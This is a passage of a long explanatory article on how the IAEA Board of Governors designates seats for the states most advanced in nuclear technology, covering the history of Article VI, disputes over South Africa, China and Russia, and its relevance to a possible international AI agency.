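# Seats for the most technologically advanced states on the IAEA Board of Governors, and whether an AI agency could copy them

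## How the IAEA is governed and who sits on its Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It helps member states use nuclear science and technology for peaceful ends, and it sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All member states meet once a year in a General Conference. For the rest of the year, a Board of Governors made up of 35 states directs the Agency's work.

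The Board has an unusual make-up. The General Conference elects 22 of its members by region, and each year the outgoing Board fills the other 13 seats by naming the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Governments were arguing about seats for advanced states before the Agency existed. The arrangement now also interests people outside the nuclear field, because proposals for an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) often take the IAEA as their model, and such an agency would have to decide what place to give the few states that lead in AI.

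### What the Agency does

US President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed the Agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the Board, the Agency has had the double task from the outset of spreading access to peaceful nuclear technology and verifying that nobody turns nuclear material into weapons.

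Under Article III of the IAEA Statute, the Agency may promote nuclear technology by training scientists, circulating technical information, setting safety standards, running its own facilities and arranging for one member to supply another with materials or equipment. Much of this work has little to do with electricity and supports cancer treatment, agriculture and water management, but reactors remain a large part of it. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the General Conference in September 2025 that nearly 40 countries were at some stage between initial studies and building their first nuclear plants, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

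The Agency's verification work is known as safeguards. A state signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then compare those declarations with what they find on site, using seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under the Statute alone, safeguards cover only projects that the Agency assists and activities that states ask it to cover. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. That treaty is the main reason the Agency's inspections matter so much to international security, and the main reason a seat on its Board matters more than a seat on the board of a technical assistance body would.

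### How the two organs divide the work

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which met for the seventieth time in September 2026. The Agency then had 181 members, according to the allAfrica news report *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna* (2026), which calls the Conference the Agency's principal policymaking forum.

The General Conference may discuss any matter within the scope of the Statute and make recommendations on it. It also elects 22 of the Board's members and approves amendments to the Statute. On much of the Agency's business, however, it can only accept or refuse what the Board puts before it. The Board draws up the budget, which the Conference can approve or return with recommendations but cannot replace with its own. A new state can join only if the Board has recommended it. The Board appoints the Director General, who heads the Agency's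 staff, for a four-year term, and the Conference approves the appointment. The Conference also approves the reports that the Agency owes to the United Nations, but Article V makes an exception for reports that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, which the Board sends directly to the UN.

The Board makes or shapes most of the Agency's important decisions. It usually meets five times a year, in March, in June, twice in September (before and after the General Conference) and in November, according to an archived version of the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. At these meetings it approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards. The Director General works under its authority and control. When inspectors report that a state has not kept to its safeguards agreement, the Board decides whether this amounts to non-compliance. If it does, the Board calls on the state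 to remedy it and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

The choice of a Director General shows how few governments are needed to settle an important question. In October 2019 the Board voted in closed session between Rafael Grossi of Argentina and Cornel Feruță of Romania. Grossi won by 24 votes to 10 (Dalton, 2019, *Agency Announces Argentina's Rafael Grossi As New Director-General*). The full membership then approved Grossi, the only candidate put to it.

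### What a seat is worth: the Iran vote of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to refer the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme to the UN Security Council. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had submitted the resolution, which asked the Director General to report Iran to the Council and the General Assembly. It passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board had found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations in an earlier resolution on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

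Iran disputed the basis of the decision. Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency later that month, complaining that the Agency had failed to condemn the attacks. Its foreign ministry argued in September 2026 that what the Board called non-compliance was the result of those attacks. Iran's representative to the Agency, Reza Najafi, addressed the Board meeting and called the resolution a political tool. Because Iran did not have a seat on the Board, he could speak against the resolution but could not vote on it.

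China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution, and Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa and Thailand were among the eight members that abstained, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026). Only 34 of the 35 members had the right to vote. (A member can lose its vote under Article XIX of the Statute, for instance by falling two years behind with its contributions.) Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa held seats for technological advancement at the time, so the advanced states do not vote as a bloc. Since these five of the 13 states with such seats withheld their support, at least 15 of the 23 votes in favour must have come from elected members.

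The referral may achieve little, because China and Russia can veto any action in the Security Council. Even so, the Board's members decided to put a state's conduct before the Council, and the Agency's other member states had no part in that decision.

### Votes and terms of office

Each member of the Board has one vote, whether the Conference elected it or the outgoing Board designated it. Most decisions, including findings of non-compliance, need a simple majority of the members present and voting. Decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority. The Board can also decide, by simple majority, to require two-thirds for other questions or types of question. Two-thirds of the Board's members, or 24 states, must be present for it to do business.

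If all 35 states vote, an ordinary question needs 18 votes to pass and the budget needs 24. The 13 designated members could block a budget by voting together, since 12 votes against are enough, but they would need five more votes to pass even an ordinary question. The 22 elected members could win any ordinary vote without the designated members, but would need two more votes to pass a budget. The Iran vote suggests that neither group is likely to vote as a bloc.

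The main advantage of a designated seat is that a state can keep it for as long as the Board designates it every year. Each designation lasts one year, from the end of one General Conference to the end of the next. Elected members serve for two years, and the Conference fills 11 of the 22 elected seats each September. But Article VI bars an elected member from winning an elected seat again for the next term, so a state that depends on elections must leave the Board after two years and wait before returning.

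### The eight areas

The Statute divides the world into eight areas for the purpose of sharing out seats:

- North America
- Latin America
- Western Europe
- Eastern Europe
- Africa
- Middle East and South Asia (MESA)
- South East Asia and the Pacific (SEAP)
- Far East

Twenty of the 22 elected seats belong to particular areas. Latin America has five, Western Europe four, Africa four, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia (MESA) two, South East Asia and the Pacific (SEAP) one, and the Far East one. The remaining two are floating seats. One is open to states from MESA, SEAP and the Far East, and the other to states from Africa, MESA and SEAP. North America has no elected seats, but its two states, Canada and the United States, both sit on the Board by designation.

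The Statute does not list which states belong to each area. Mayhew found that some governments proposed such lists during the drafting in 1956, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The area groups decide their own membership, and a state that no group has admitted cannot stand for election. The groups do not always follow geography. Mexico belongs to Latin America, and the Philippines belongs to the Far East, while neighbouring Malaysia belongs to SEAP.

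The groups also do much of the choosing before the General Conference votes. In 2025 the Far East agreed on the Philippines as its candidate only after an intense election campaign, according to *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body* (2025), an announcement of the result. The Conference then elected the Philippines by acclamation, without a ballot.

### The Board for 2026–2027

The Conference elected 11 new members on 17 September 2026. They joined the 11 states elected to two-year terms in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Nigeria's foreign ministry listed all 35 members in a statement carried by Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026). The 13 states on the list that were not elected in either year are the designated members, which the Board chose at its meeting of 8 to 12 June 2026. At that meeting, the European Union took note of the decision and objected to Russia's place among them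 (*EU Statement on Agenda item 8*, 2026).

| Area | Designated (until September 2027) | Elected in 2025 (until September 2027) | Elected in 2026 (until September 2028) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none | none | 2 |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico | 6 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden | 8 |
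| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria | 5 |
| MESA | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | 4 |
| SEAP | Australia | none | Malaysia, New Zealand | 3 |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | none | 3 |
| **All areas** | **13** | **11** | **11** | **35** |

Western Europe has the most members, with eight, and four of them hold designated seats. Africa has one designated member and four elected ones. The floating seats have gone to the Middle East and South Asia, which has three elected members instead of its fixed two, and to South East Asia and the Pacific, which has two instead of one. Africa held one of the floating seats the year before, when Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Niger and Togo all sat as elected members, so its total has fallen from six to five. Angola's embassy in Austria nevertheless described the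 country as joining a group of six seats reserved for Africa, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The Statute does not guarantee Africa six seats, and it reaches that number when it wins a floating seat. An amendment approved in 1999 would change these numbers by raising the Board's membership to 43, but it is still not in force.

Most of the designated members are the same from year to year. The Board's list for 2025–2026, in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), differs from the present one by two names, with Brazil and the Netherlands in the seats that Argentina and Italy have now. Argentina and Italy were already on the Board as elected members whose terms ended in September 2026. The bar on re-election would have forced both of them off, but it covers only elected seats, so they could stay as designated members. Brazil moved from a designated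 seat to an elected one, and the Netherlands left the Board.

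## Designation by the outgoing Board

The outgoing Board alone decides which states receive designated seats, and the General Conference has no power to approve or reject its choice. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), a note from the Board, only informed the Conference which twelve states the Board had chosen.

Designated seats are not permanent in law. The IAEA Statute names no state and leaves the choice to the Board each year, whereas the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. Designated seats also carry no veto. The Board is supposed to apply a technical test when it designates states, while the Conference can elect states to the other seats for any reason, within the regional quotas.

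### The rule, step by step

Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute requires the outgoing Board to designate "the ten members most advanced in the technology of atomic ...". The production of source materials (natural or depleted uranium and thorium, from which nuclear fuel is made) counts towards how advanced a member is. The Board must then add the most advanced member from each of the Statute's eight areas that has none of those ten.

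The Board therefore has to choose the ten first, so that it knows which areas have no member among them. For 2026–2027 the ten are most probably Canada, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Russia, India, China and Japan. None of these is in Latin America, Africa or SEAP, so the Board adds Argentina, South Africa and Australia as the most advanced states in those areas, which brings the total to 13.

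Nobody outside the Board can be sure which ten states it designated as the most advanced, because its lists do not separate them from the states added by area. Mayhew found that the Board's memorandum separated the two groups only at the first General Conference, in 1957. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1959) puts them in a single list.

Some of the ranking can still be worked out. The second step gives an area one seat at most, and only if none of the ten is there. So where an area has two or more designated members, all of them must belong to the ten. Eight states qualify this way, two from North America, four from Western Europe and two from the Far East. The other two must come from Russia, India, Argentina, South Africa and Australia, each the only designated member from its area. Russia is an obvious choice and India a likely one, but the published list would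 look the same if the Board had counted Argentina among the ten instead of India. All five get a seat either way, so the Board never has to say how it ranks them.

The Statute does not specify 13 designated members. The number depends on how many of the eight areas the ten cover. If Brazil replaced Italy among the ten, Latin America would lose the area seat that Argentina now holds, and there would be 12 designated members. If South Korea replaced India instead, the Middle East and South Asia would have no member among the ten and would gain an area seat, making 14. In theory the number could fall to 10, if the ten covered all eight areas, or rise to 17, if they all came from one. The number of elected members is fixed at 22, so the whole Board could have 32 to 39 members. The states that redrafted the article in 1970 knew the number could vary. Mayhew records that they wrote nine "most advanced"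 members into the text and expected three more "in practice".

### How the Board draws up its list

The Board must designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference begins. The Conference meets in September, so the Board's June meeting is the last regular one that leaves enough time. The Board made its 1959 designations on 23 June and also chose the present designated members in June.

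The Chair of the Board usually consults the members and then presents a list, which the Board accepts without a vote. A vote would require only a simple majority. Article VI does not bar a state from voting on its own designation, but the designated members are too few to keep their seats by their votes alone.

The Board designates some of its members in June and the Conference elects the rest in September, so a state that loses its designation can still seek an elected seat. When the Board designates a state that would otherwise have needed an elected seat, another state in its region can take that seat.

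### De facto permanent members

According to Mayhew, the United States said during a 1969 review of Article VI that the designated seats already functioned as "11 de facto permanent members". Other governments used similar language. Czechoslovakia complained in 1970 about Western Europe's share of the "permanent seats". The IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977) shows Zaire's delegate telling the General Conference in 1976 that South Africa had the status of a permanent member. From 2015, Iran objected to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of certain advanced states.

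The lists largely confirm them. Eight states held seats under the "most advanced" rule in all six years compared below: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, and the Soviet Union (later Russia). The table gives the others. The names for 1957, 1963 and 1973 come from Mayhew, and those for 1977 follow from the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977).

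| Board formed in | Latin America | Africa | Western Europe (besides France and the UK) | Far East (besides Japan) | Total, with the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Brazil | South Africa | none | none | 10 |
| 1963 | Argentina | South Africa | none | none | 10 |
| 1973 | Brazil | South Africa | West Germany, Italy | none | 12 |
| 1977 | Brazil | Egypt | West Germany, Italy | none | 12 |
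| 2025 | Brazil | South Africa | Germany, Netherlands | China | 13 |
| 2026 | Argentina | South Africa | Germany, Italy | China | 13 |

(The totals for 1957 and 1963 leave out three more designated seats, for producers of source material and a supplier of technical assistance. No state could hold one of those two years running, and the amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished them.)

Of the ten states in the 1957 group, nine have designated seats today, if Russia counts as the Soviet Union. The tenth, Brazil, is on the Board as an elected member. Most newcomers got in when states amended the Statute to enlarge the top group, from five to nine in 1973 and then to ten for China. One state has taken a seat from another much less often.

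Argentina and Brazil are a special case because they take turns holding a designated seat. In each of the six years, the one without it was on the Board as an elected member. Since the ban on immediate re-election does not apply to designated seats, the two can swap seats and both stay on the Board. This may also explain the American figure of 11. There were only ten "most advanced" seats in 1969, but a count of states that were always on the Board would have included both Argentina and Brazil.

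This is hard to reconcile with the Statute, which requires the Board to name "the member most advanced" in the area, in the singular. Two countries can be so close that an honest judge might pick either. But if Argentina did overtake Brazil, it did so in the same year that Argentina's own elected term ended.

Something similar seems to happen with one of the Western European seats. Italy replaced the Netherlands in 2026, also at the end of an elected term. Two consecutive lists are thin evidence for a regular rotation, but the exchange is still odd because Western Europe already has France, Germany and the United Kingdom among the ten. It therefore has no claim to an area seat, and Article VI does not reserve a fourth place for it. The vacancy was in principle open to any member of the Agency, including South Korea, but it went to another Western European state.

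### South Africa loses its seat to Egypt

South Africa held a designated seat for the Agency's first twenty years and had the strongest technical claim in Africa. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984), it had run a research reactor since 1965 and a pilot uranium enrichment plant since 1971. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the reactor in 1975, and South Africa turned to making its own. It was also a large uranium producer, at about 6,000 tonnes a year in the early 1980s.

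In September 1976, at the General Conference in Rio de Janeiro, 24 states proposed a resolution against South Africa's designation as the member for Africa. The IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) asked the Board to review this annual designation. It argued that the apartheid government had no claim to represent the continent's interests and that South Africa did not cooperate with the rest of Africa in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Conference's President said that no vote was needed, although some members had reservations, and the Conference adopted the resolution.

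South Africa's delegate replied the same day in a statement circulated as the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976). His government read the Statute as allowing the Board to consider only a state's technology, its production of source material and its location. He argued that no resolution of the General Conference could alter the Board's duty to apply those criteria, and that the Agency could ignore its Statute "only at the risk of its own destruction".

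The disagreement comes down to what an area seat is for. If its holder represents the area, then a government that the whole area rejects is a bad choice. If the area merely tells the Board where to look for an advanced state, the neighbours' opinion of that state does not matter. I think the text favours the second reading, 

because paragraph A.1 is about where a state is "located", and the word "representatives" occurs only in paragraph A.2, on the elected seats. The critics had some support in Article III, which obliges the Agency to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations. Their resolution accused South Africa of violating exactly those principles. But Article III does not deal with who may sit on the Board.

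In June 1977 the Board decided that Egypt should replace South Africa "as the most advanced Member State for the area of Africa", in the words of the IAEA report of 1984. This gave the critics the result they wanted, but the Board did not adopt their reasoning, at least on paper. It applied the statutory formula to a state with a weaker technical claim.

Egypt was a convenient choice because it was already on the Board. It had won a floating seat in 1976 with 67 of the 69 valid votes, and its designation freed that seat a year early. Senegal won the seat in September 1977, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). At the same session, Zaire's delegate welcomed the replacement of South Africa. He argued that the Board's "delicate balance" had once been between East and West but now had to be between advanced and developing countries.

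Several designated members disliked this reasoning. In a separate dispute that month over South Africa's credentials, the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Japan maintained that the committee examining the credentials should not consider a government's political character, according to an IAEA report.

The Agency survived, contrary to South Africa's warning, and its inspectors kept applying safeguards at the research reactor. It is harder to tell whether losing the seat made South Africa less cooperative. The Agency had sent it a draft safeguards agreement for a larger enrichment plant in 1976–77, but the talks were dormant from 1980 until 1984. Other disputes could explain that pause just as well. The General Conference rejected South Africa's credentials in 1979, and the Board excluded it from a committee on nuclear supply in 1981.

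After apartheid ended, the African group took South Africa back, and the Board eventually did too. In October 2016 South Africa was elected to chair the Board for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016). In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the country's foreign ministry (DIRCO) attributes its designated seat to its advanced nuclear infrastructure. But South Africa already had a good part of that infrastructure when it lost the seat, so the decisive change was in its government.

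### A seat for China

China's arrival in 1984 caused no such trouble. David Fischer notes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that China had been a nuclear-weapon state since 1964. Nobody seems to have questioned that it belonged among the most advanced. The difficulty was making room for it without removing another member. Mayhew reports that in June 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend raising the top group from nine to ten. The General Conference approved the amendment that autumn, by which time the same governments had spent seven years arguing about adding a few elected seats.

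An amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the Agency's members have accepted it, which took five years in this case. The amendment entered into force on 28 December 1989 according to the Statute, but in 1990 according to Mayhew. China had a designated seat from 1984, before the amendment took effect, and the Board had 35 members from then on.

The old rule could produce this result without an amendment because it did not fix the number of designated members. If the Board placed China among the nine and moved India out, the Middle East and South Asia would no longer have a state in the top group. India would then keep its seat as the most advanced member of its area, and the number of designated members would rise from 12 to 13. Whether or not the Board reasoned this way, it did not have to tell anyone about a demotion, because its lists did not show which states were in the nine.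 The amendment made room for both China and India in the top group.

### Objections to Russia

Russia's designation has drawn objections since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Union objected again in June 2026, but the Board still designated Russia.

South Africa's case is the obvious precedent for removing a state because of its government's conduct, but it would be awkward to apply to Russia. The Board would have to rank ten other states above Russia and, because Eastern Europe must have a designated member, name another state there as more advanced. In 1977 the Board had to make an implausible claim about only one area, and most of the governments in that area wanted it to. There are few legal obstacles, though. Article VI does not require the Board to give reasons and provides for no review of its ranking, so a simple majority could remove Russia.

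The technical criterion therefore constrains the Board mainly by making some choices embarrassing. A list without the United States or France would be hard to defend, and no Board has tried. Between close competitors such as Argentina and Brazil, the criterion allows an arrangement that suits both. It did not protect South Africa in 1977, when the country was isolated, even though South Africa had the stronger technical claim.

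## Why advanced states were given seats of their own

The drafters of the Statute first based Board seats on contributions. In March 1954 the United States sent the Soviet Union a first outline of the Agency, which put "the principal contributors" on the Board and suggested special voting rights for them on matters such as the allocation of nuclear material. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiator, trace how that outline became the Statute in *Atoms for Peace* (1957). Over the next two years the negotiators added two more grounds for a seat: producing source material and being advanced in nuclear technology. Since 1973, advancement has been the only one of these three grounds with its own seats.

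### From contributors to advanced states

Contributions came first because the Agency was meant to work partly as a bank. States with fissionable material (enriched uranium or plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb) would deposit some of it, and the Agency would supply it to states that wanted reactors. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada produced such material in quantity. Some other countries, such as South Africa and Belgium, had uranium, while Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had technical skill but no uranium. Most members would have neither uranium nor technical skill and would receive more than they gave.

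The United States worked out a draft statute with Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa, and in August 1955 sent it to all 84 states that belonged to the United Nations or its specialised agencies. The draft provided for a Board of 16, with five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material, five for the main producers and contributors of source material, and six elected by the General Conference. Each of the eight drafting states could hope for one of the ten designated seats. About 40 governments sent comments. According to Mayhew, Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

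The negotiators had considered two simpler methods. The first was to weight each state's vote by its contributions, but they could not agree how to compare the value of different materials. The second was to give the leading atomic powers permanent seats, which they gave up because nobody could devise lasting criteria for choosing those states. In July 1955 the Soviet Union insisted that no state should have a privileged position in the Agency, but in October it proposed permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Designation by the outgoing Board avoided the need for lasting criteria, since the Board had to make a judgement only about the coming year.

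Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union then joined the talks, and the group of twelve met in Washington from February to April 1956. Its draft raised the Board to 23 members and dropped the requirement that a state contribute something to be designated. It also introduced the "most advanced" rule, with five states in the top group instead of today's ten. India had been the first to suggest eight geographic areas, and the final list stayed close to its proposal. The draft also cut the separate seats for producers of source material from five to two, gave one seat to a supplier of technical assistance, and raised the number of elected members from six to ten.

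The twelve approved the draft unanimously, although Australia, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union had reservations about some provisions. According to *Negotiating Verification*, a history of the Agency's safeguards, the group voted on the Statute as a whole at the Soviet delegate's suggestion, so the result did not reflect disputes over single articles.

At the conference in New York that autumn, all twelve urged the other governments to leave the formula alone. The American delegate called it a finely balanced compromise in which changing one small part would affect the whole. All five amendments on the Board's composition failed, including two that would have given Africa and the Middle East more seats. The conference adopted Article VI by 71 votes to one, with three abstentions. The critics won two concessions. Governments would review the Statute at the fifth General Conference,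 and Asian, African and Latin American states would take all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission, the temporary body that named the first designated members.

### The first Board

The Preparatory Commission made its designations in the summer of 1957, and the first General Conference elected the other ten members in October.

| Ground for the seat | Members of the first Board | Seats |
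|---|---|---|
| Five most advanced | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 5 |
| Most advanced in an area without one of the five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa | 5 |
| Producer of source material | Czechoslovakia, Portugal | 2 |
| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden | 1 |
| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey | 10 |
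| **Total** | | **23** |

Eleven of the twelve states that had negotiated the formula received designated seats under it. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four producers that the Statute listed by name, and had to wait only a year for its turn. Of the 13 designated members, only Japan and Sweden had not been in the negotiating group. This was to some extent self-dealing, but most of the twelve were in the talks because they had nuclear technology or uranium, so any rule that rewarded either would have favoured them.

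The designated members also held 13 of the 23 votes, enough to pass an ordinary resolution without the support of any elected member. Today's designated members do not have enough votes to do this.

### The case for designated seats

The case for giving advanced states seats without an election rests on three claims: the Agency needs the states that hold the technology, those states will not join a body that can outvote them on it, and a Board that includes them will make better decisions because they understand the subject.

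The Agency's need for the advanced states was hard to dispute in 1956. Without the United States, it would have had almost nothing to distribute. On the last day of the New York conference, the United States promised it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet Union had offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material and Britain 20.

But a need for contributions is a reason to reward states for contributing, while the Statute rewards them for being able to contribute. Denmark and Iran proposed that the Board should consider contributions when designating the most advanced members. The Danish delegate told the conference that nobody present would want a state to hold such a seat if it was unwilling to contribute. The Philippines made the same point about the uranium producers and asked what good they would do the Agency if they gave it nothing. South Africa's delegate replied that it would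 be difficult to value contributions, or even to decide which transactions counted, and Denmark and Iran withdrew their amendment. The difficulty was real and had already helped to defeat weighted voting. Still, as Bechhoefer and Stein observed, the resulting rule allowed the top five to keep their seats "regardless of whether they actually contribute".

Denmark also raised a broader objection, warning in its written comments on the 1955 draft of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". It was writing about the seats for uranium producers, but the complaint applies to any seat that a state holds without election. Article IV of the Statute bases the Agency on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Unelected seats depart from that principle, even though the Agency's need for certain states may be a good reason for them.

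The claim that leading states would refuse to join a body that could outvote them is harder to document. None of the delegates whom Mayhew quotes from 1955 and 1956 said so outright. Still, the American outline included special voting rights, and the Soviet Union asked for a three-quarters majority on financial decisions, which suggests that governments had the possibility in mind. The leading states could also have managed without the Agency. By early 1957 the United States had negotiated its own nuclear cooperation agreements with nearly 40 countries, and any state that could get better terms from the United States had little reason to apply to the Agency.

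The designated seats gave leading states little protection from being outvoted, if that was their purpose. Each of the top five had one vote out of 23, and the five included states on both sides of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had only two allies on the first Board, Czechoslovakia and Romania. By 1961 it was complaining of an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies, but it remained a member.

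A leading state's main protection was Article IX of the Statute rather than its guaranteed seat. In the original text, printed in the UK Government's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), Article IX lets members make available such quantities of fissionable material "as they deem advisable", on terms they agree with the Agency. A majority of the Board could therefore decide what to do with material that a state had offered, but could not make the state offer any, so a leading state could tolerate losing votes. A guaranteed seat gave it a continuous say in the Agency's rules, which was valuable but well short of control.

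Burma worried about the opposite danger, that a few countries would outvote everyone else. It wrote that reserving seats for the main uranium producers could lead to a "monopoly" on the Board. The final formula cut those seats from five to two, but the designated members as a group still had a majority. The ten elected members could block a budget, but they needed votes from designated members to pass anything.

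The American negotiator Morehead Patterson argued that the membership as a whole could not deal with the Agency's day-to-day technical problems. This is a good argument for a small Board, but it does not show which states should sit on it, since a country without a reactor can still appoint a physicist as its governor. The better argument for seating advanced states is that governments that have run reactors and handled plutonium are likely to know which controls are practical and where somebody might divert material.

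Egypt accepted for the sake of argument that superiority in atomic energy could be a ground for membership, but said that countries claiming to be superior should then have to prove it. The Statute contains no such requirement, so a state can receive a seat for expertise that no one has shown it has.

India's objection went further, because it would hold even if the advanced states were as expert as they claimed. Its delegate said in March 1956 that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board, and that this would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The Board would decide which states received nuclear material and what controls came with it. Safeguards would apply to the recipients, and the leading producers did not expect to ask for help, so they would be writing rules for other countries' reactors. India argued in New York that the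 Board could use its control over plutonium and other by-products to keep countries from the fuel they needed for their development, for political or economic reasons unrelated to safety. The United States answered that looser controls would leave stockpiles of such material in many parts of the world, with few peaceful uses for it.

Both sides had a point, because the advanced states knew most about the danger of plutonium and also had the most to gain from controlling its supply. A test of technical advancement cannot separate that knowledge from that interest. Spreading the designated seats over eight areas partly met India's concern, since the top five could not fill them all. It also gave India a seat, as the most advanced state in South Asia. India eventually accepted the article as a product of "give and take on all sides".

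### How uranium mining came to count as advancement

The words "including the production of source materials" are an odd addition to a test of technology, because a country can mine and sell large amounts of uranium without being able to build a reactor. South Africa was such a country when it took its seat in 1957. According to *Into the Cold War*, a history of South Africa's nuclear programme, the country had mined uranium commercially since 1952, and by 1959 it had 26 mines supplying 17 processing plants. But its cabinet did not approve a nuclear research programme until September 1959.

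The same history quotes the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who credits South Africa with getting source materials into the formula. South Africa was isolated at the United Nations and could not expect to win an elected seat, so it needed a criterion it could meet without other states' votes. The historian Gabrielle Hecht (2012), in *An elemental force*, adds a commercial motive. South Africa's uranium contracts with the United States and Britain would soon run out, and it wanted a say in how an international market developed. Hecht also says the Suez crisis made South Africa seem more acceptable than Egypt or Israel as the member for the region.

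South Africa was probably not alone in wanting the phrase, since Australia also had uranium and obtained an area seat. The 1955 draft had reserved five places for producers, and the negotiators later cut these to two, so the phrase may have saved a position that South Africa was about to lose. Without the phrase, the Preparatory Commission would have had to compare South Africa's nuclear research with that of Egypt and Israel, and South Africa had little research to show.

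*Africa and the Nuclear World* (Hecht 2009) argues that purely technical criteria have never settled what counts as "nuclear". Uranium mining helped to make South Africa the leading nuclear state of its region in 1957. Yet a 1995 US government report on proliferation listed no nuclear activities in Gabon, Namibia or Niger, which together produced over a quarter of the world's uranium that year. The work was much the same, but South Africa had taken part when governments drafted the definition.

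### The producers' and supplier's seats, and their abolition

Counting uranium production toward a state's advancement did not help every producer. Belgium and Portugal could not win an area seat because Britain and France, both among the top five, already represented Western Europe. Czechoslovakia and Poland could not win one because the Soviet Union, also in the top five, represented Eastern Europe. Belgium argued in the working group that the producers, "without whom there would be no Agency", should have seats "as a right". The twelve responded by naming the four countries in the Statute and giving them two seats to share.

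No state could hold such a seat two years running, so the four had to alternate in pairs. Czechoslovakia and Portugal served on the first Board, and Belgium and Poland had to follow. Each pair had one member from each side of the Cold War. Sweden held the seat for a supplier of technical assistance in 1957, and Norway held it in 1963. That seat suited such countries well because they had skills to offer but no uranium and no chance of a place among the top five.

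These three seats were the weakest of the designated seats from the start. At the New York conference the Philippines proposed making them all elected, though it did not press for a vote. Delegates also expected the planned review to reconsider the producers' seats, because many more countries were likely to mine uranium or thorium on a large scale within five years, and a fixed list of names would leave them out. Belgium's claim rested on its colony, the Congo, which had supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Congo became independent in 1960, but the Statute kept naming Belgium as a producer for another 13 years.

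The amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished all three seats, probably because the reasons for them had largely gone. Uranium was no longer scarce. The United States had found enough at home to tell South Africa that it would stop buying foreign ore, so Belgium's argument that there could be no Agency without the producers had lost its force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had also made inspection a far more important part of the Agency's work than supplying material. The countries concerned needed special seats less, too, because the same amendment enlarged the "most advanced" group and raised the number of elected members from 12 to 22. Designated members lost their majority, going from 13 of 25 seats to 12 of 34.

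The amendment left the words "including the production of source materials" in place, so uranium mining still counted towards a seat on the Board, even though a 1968 Agency safeguards document had excluded mines and ore-processing plants from its definition of a principal nuclear facility. Hecht attributes this exclusion to lobbying by uranium producers, above all South Africa, which wanted to sell ore without inspections and by then had other facilities to support its claim to be a nuclear state.

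## What "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" means

The IAEA Statute counts the production of source materials as part of being "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", but does not otherwise define the phrase. A state could therefore claim to be advanced because it runs many reactors, designs its own, can enrich uranium, or makes good use of radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements) to diagnose and treat disease. These criteria favour different countries.

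Since 1969 governments have tried several times to replace the phrase with a test. By 1997 they had largely agreed on which factors the Board should consider, but not on how much each should count.

### The search for a single measure

During the 1969 review of Article VI, Belgium argued that the Board should consider a state's installed nuclear generating capacity and its part in the fuel cycle, not only its general level of technology. The fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use. After mining, a conversion plant prepares the uranium chemically, an enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope that fissions easily, and a fabrication plant makes the fuel. A reprocessing plant can later recover uranium and plutonium from the spent fuel.

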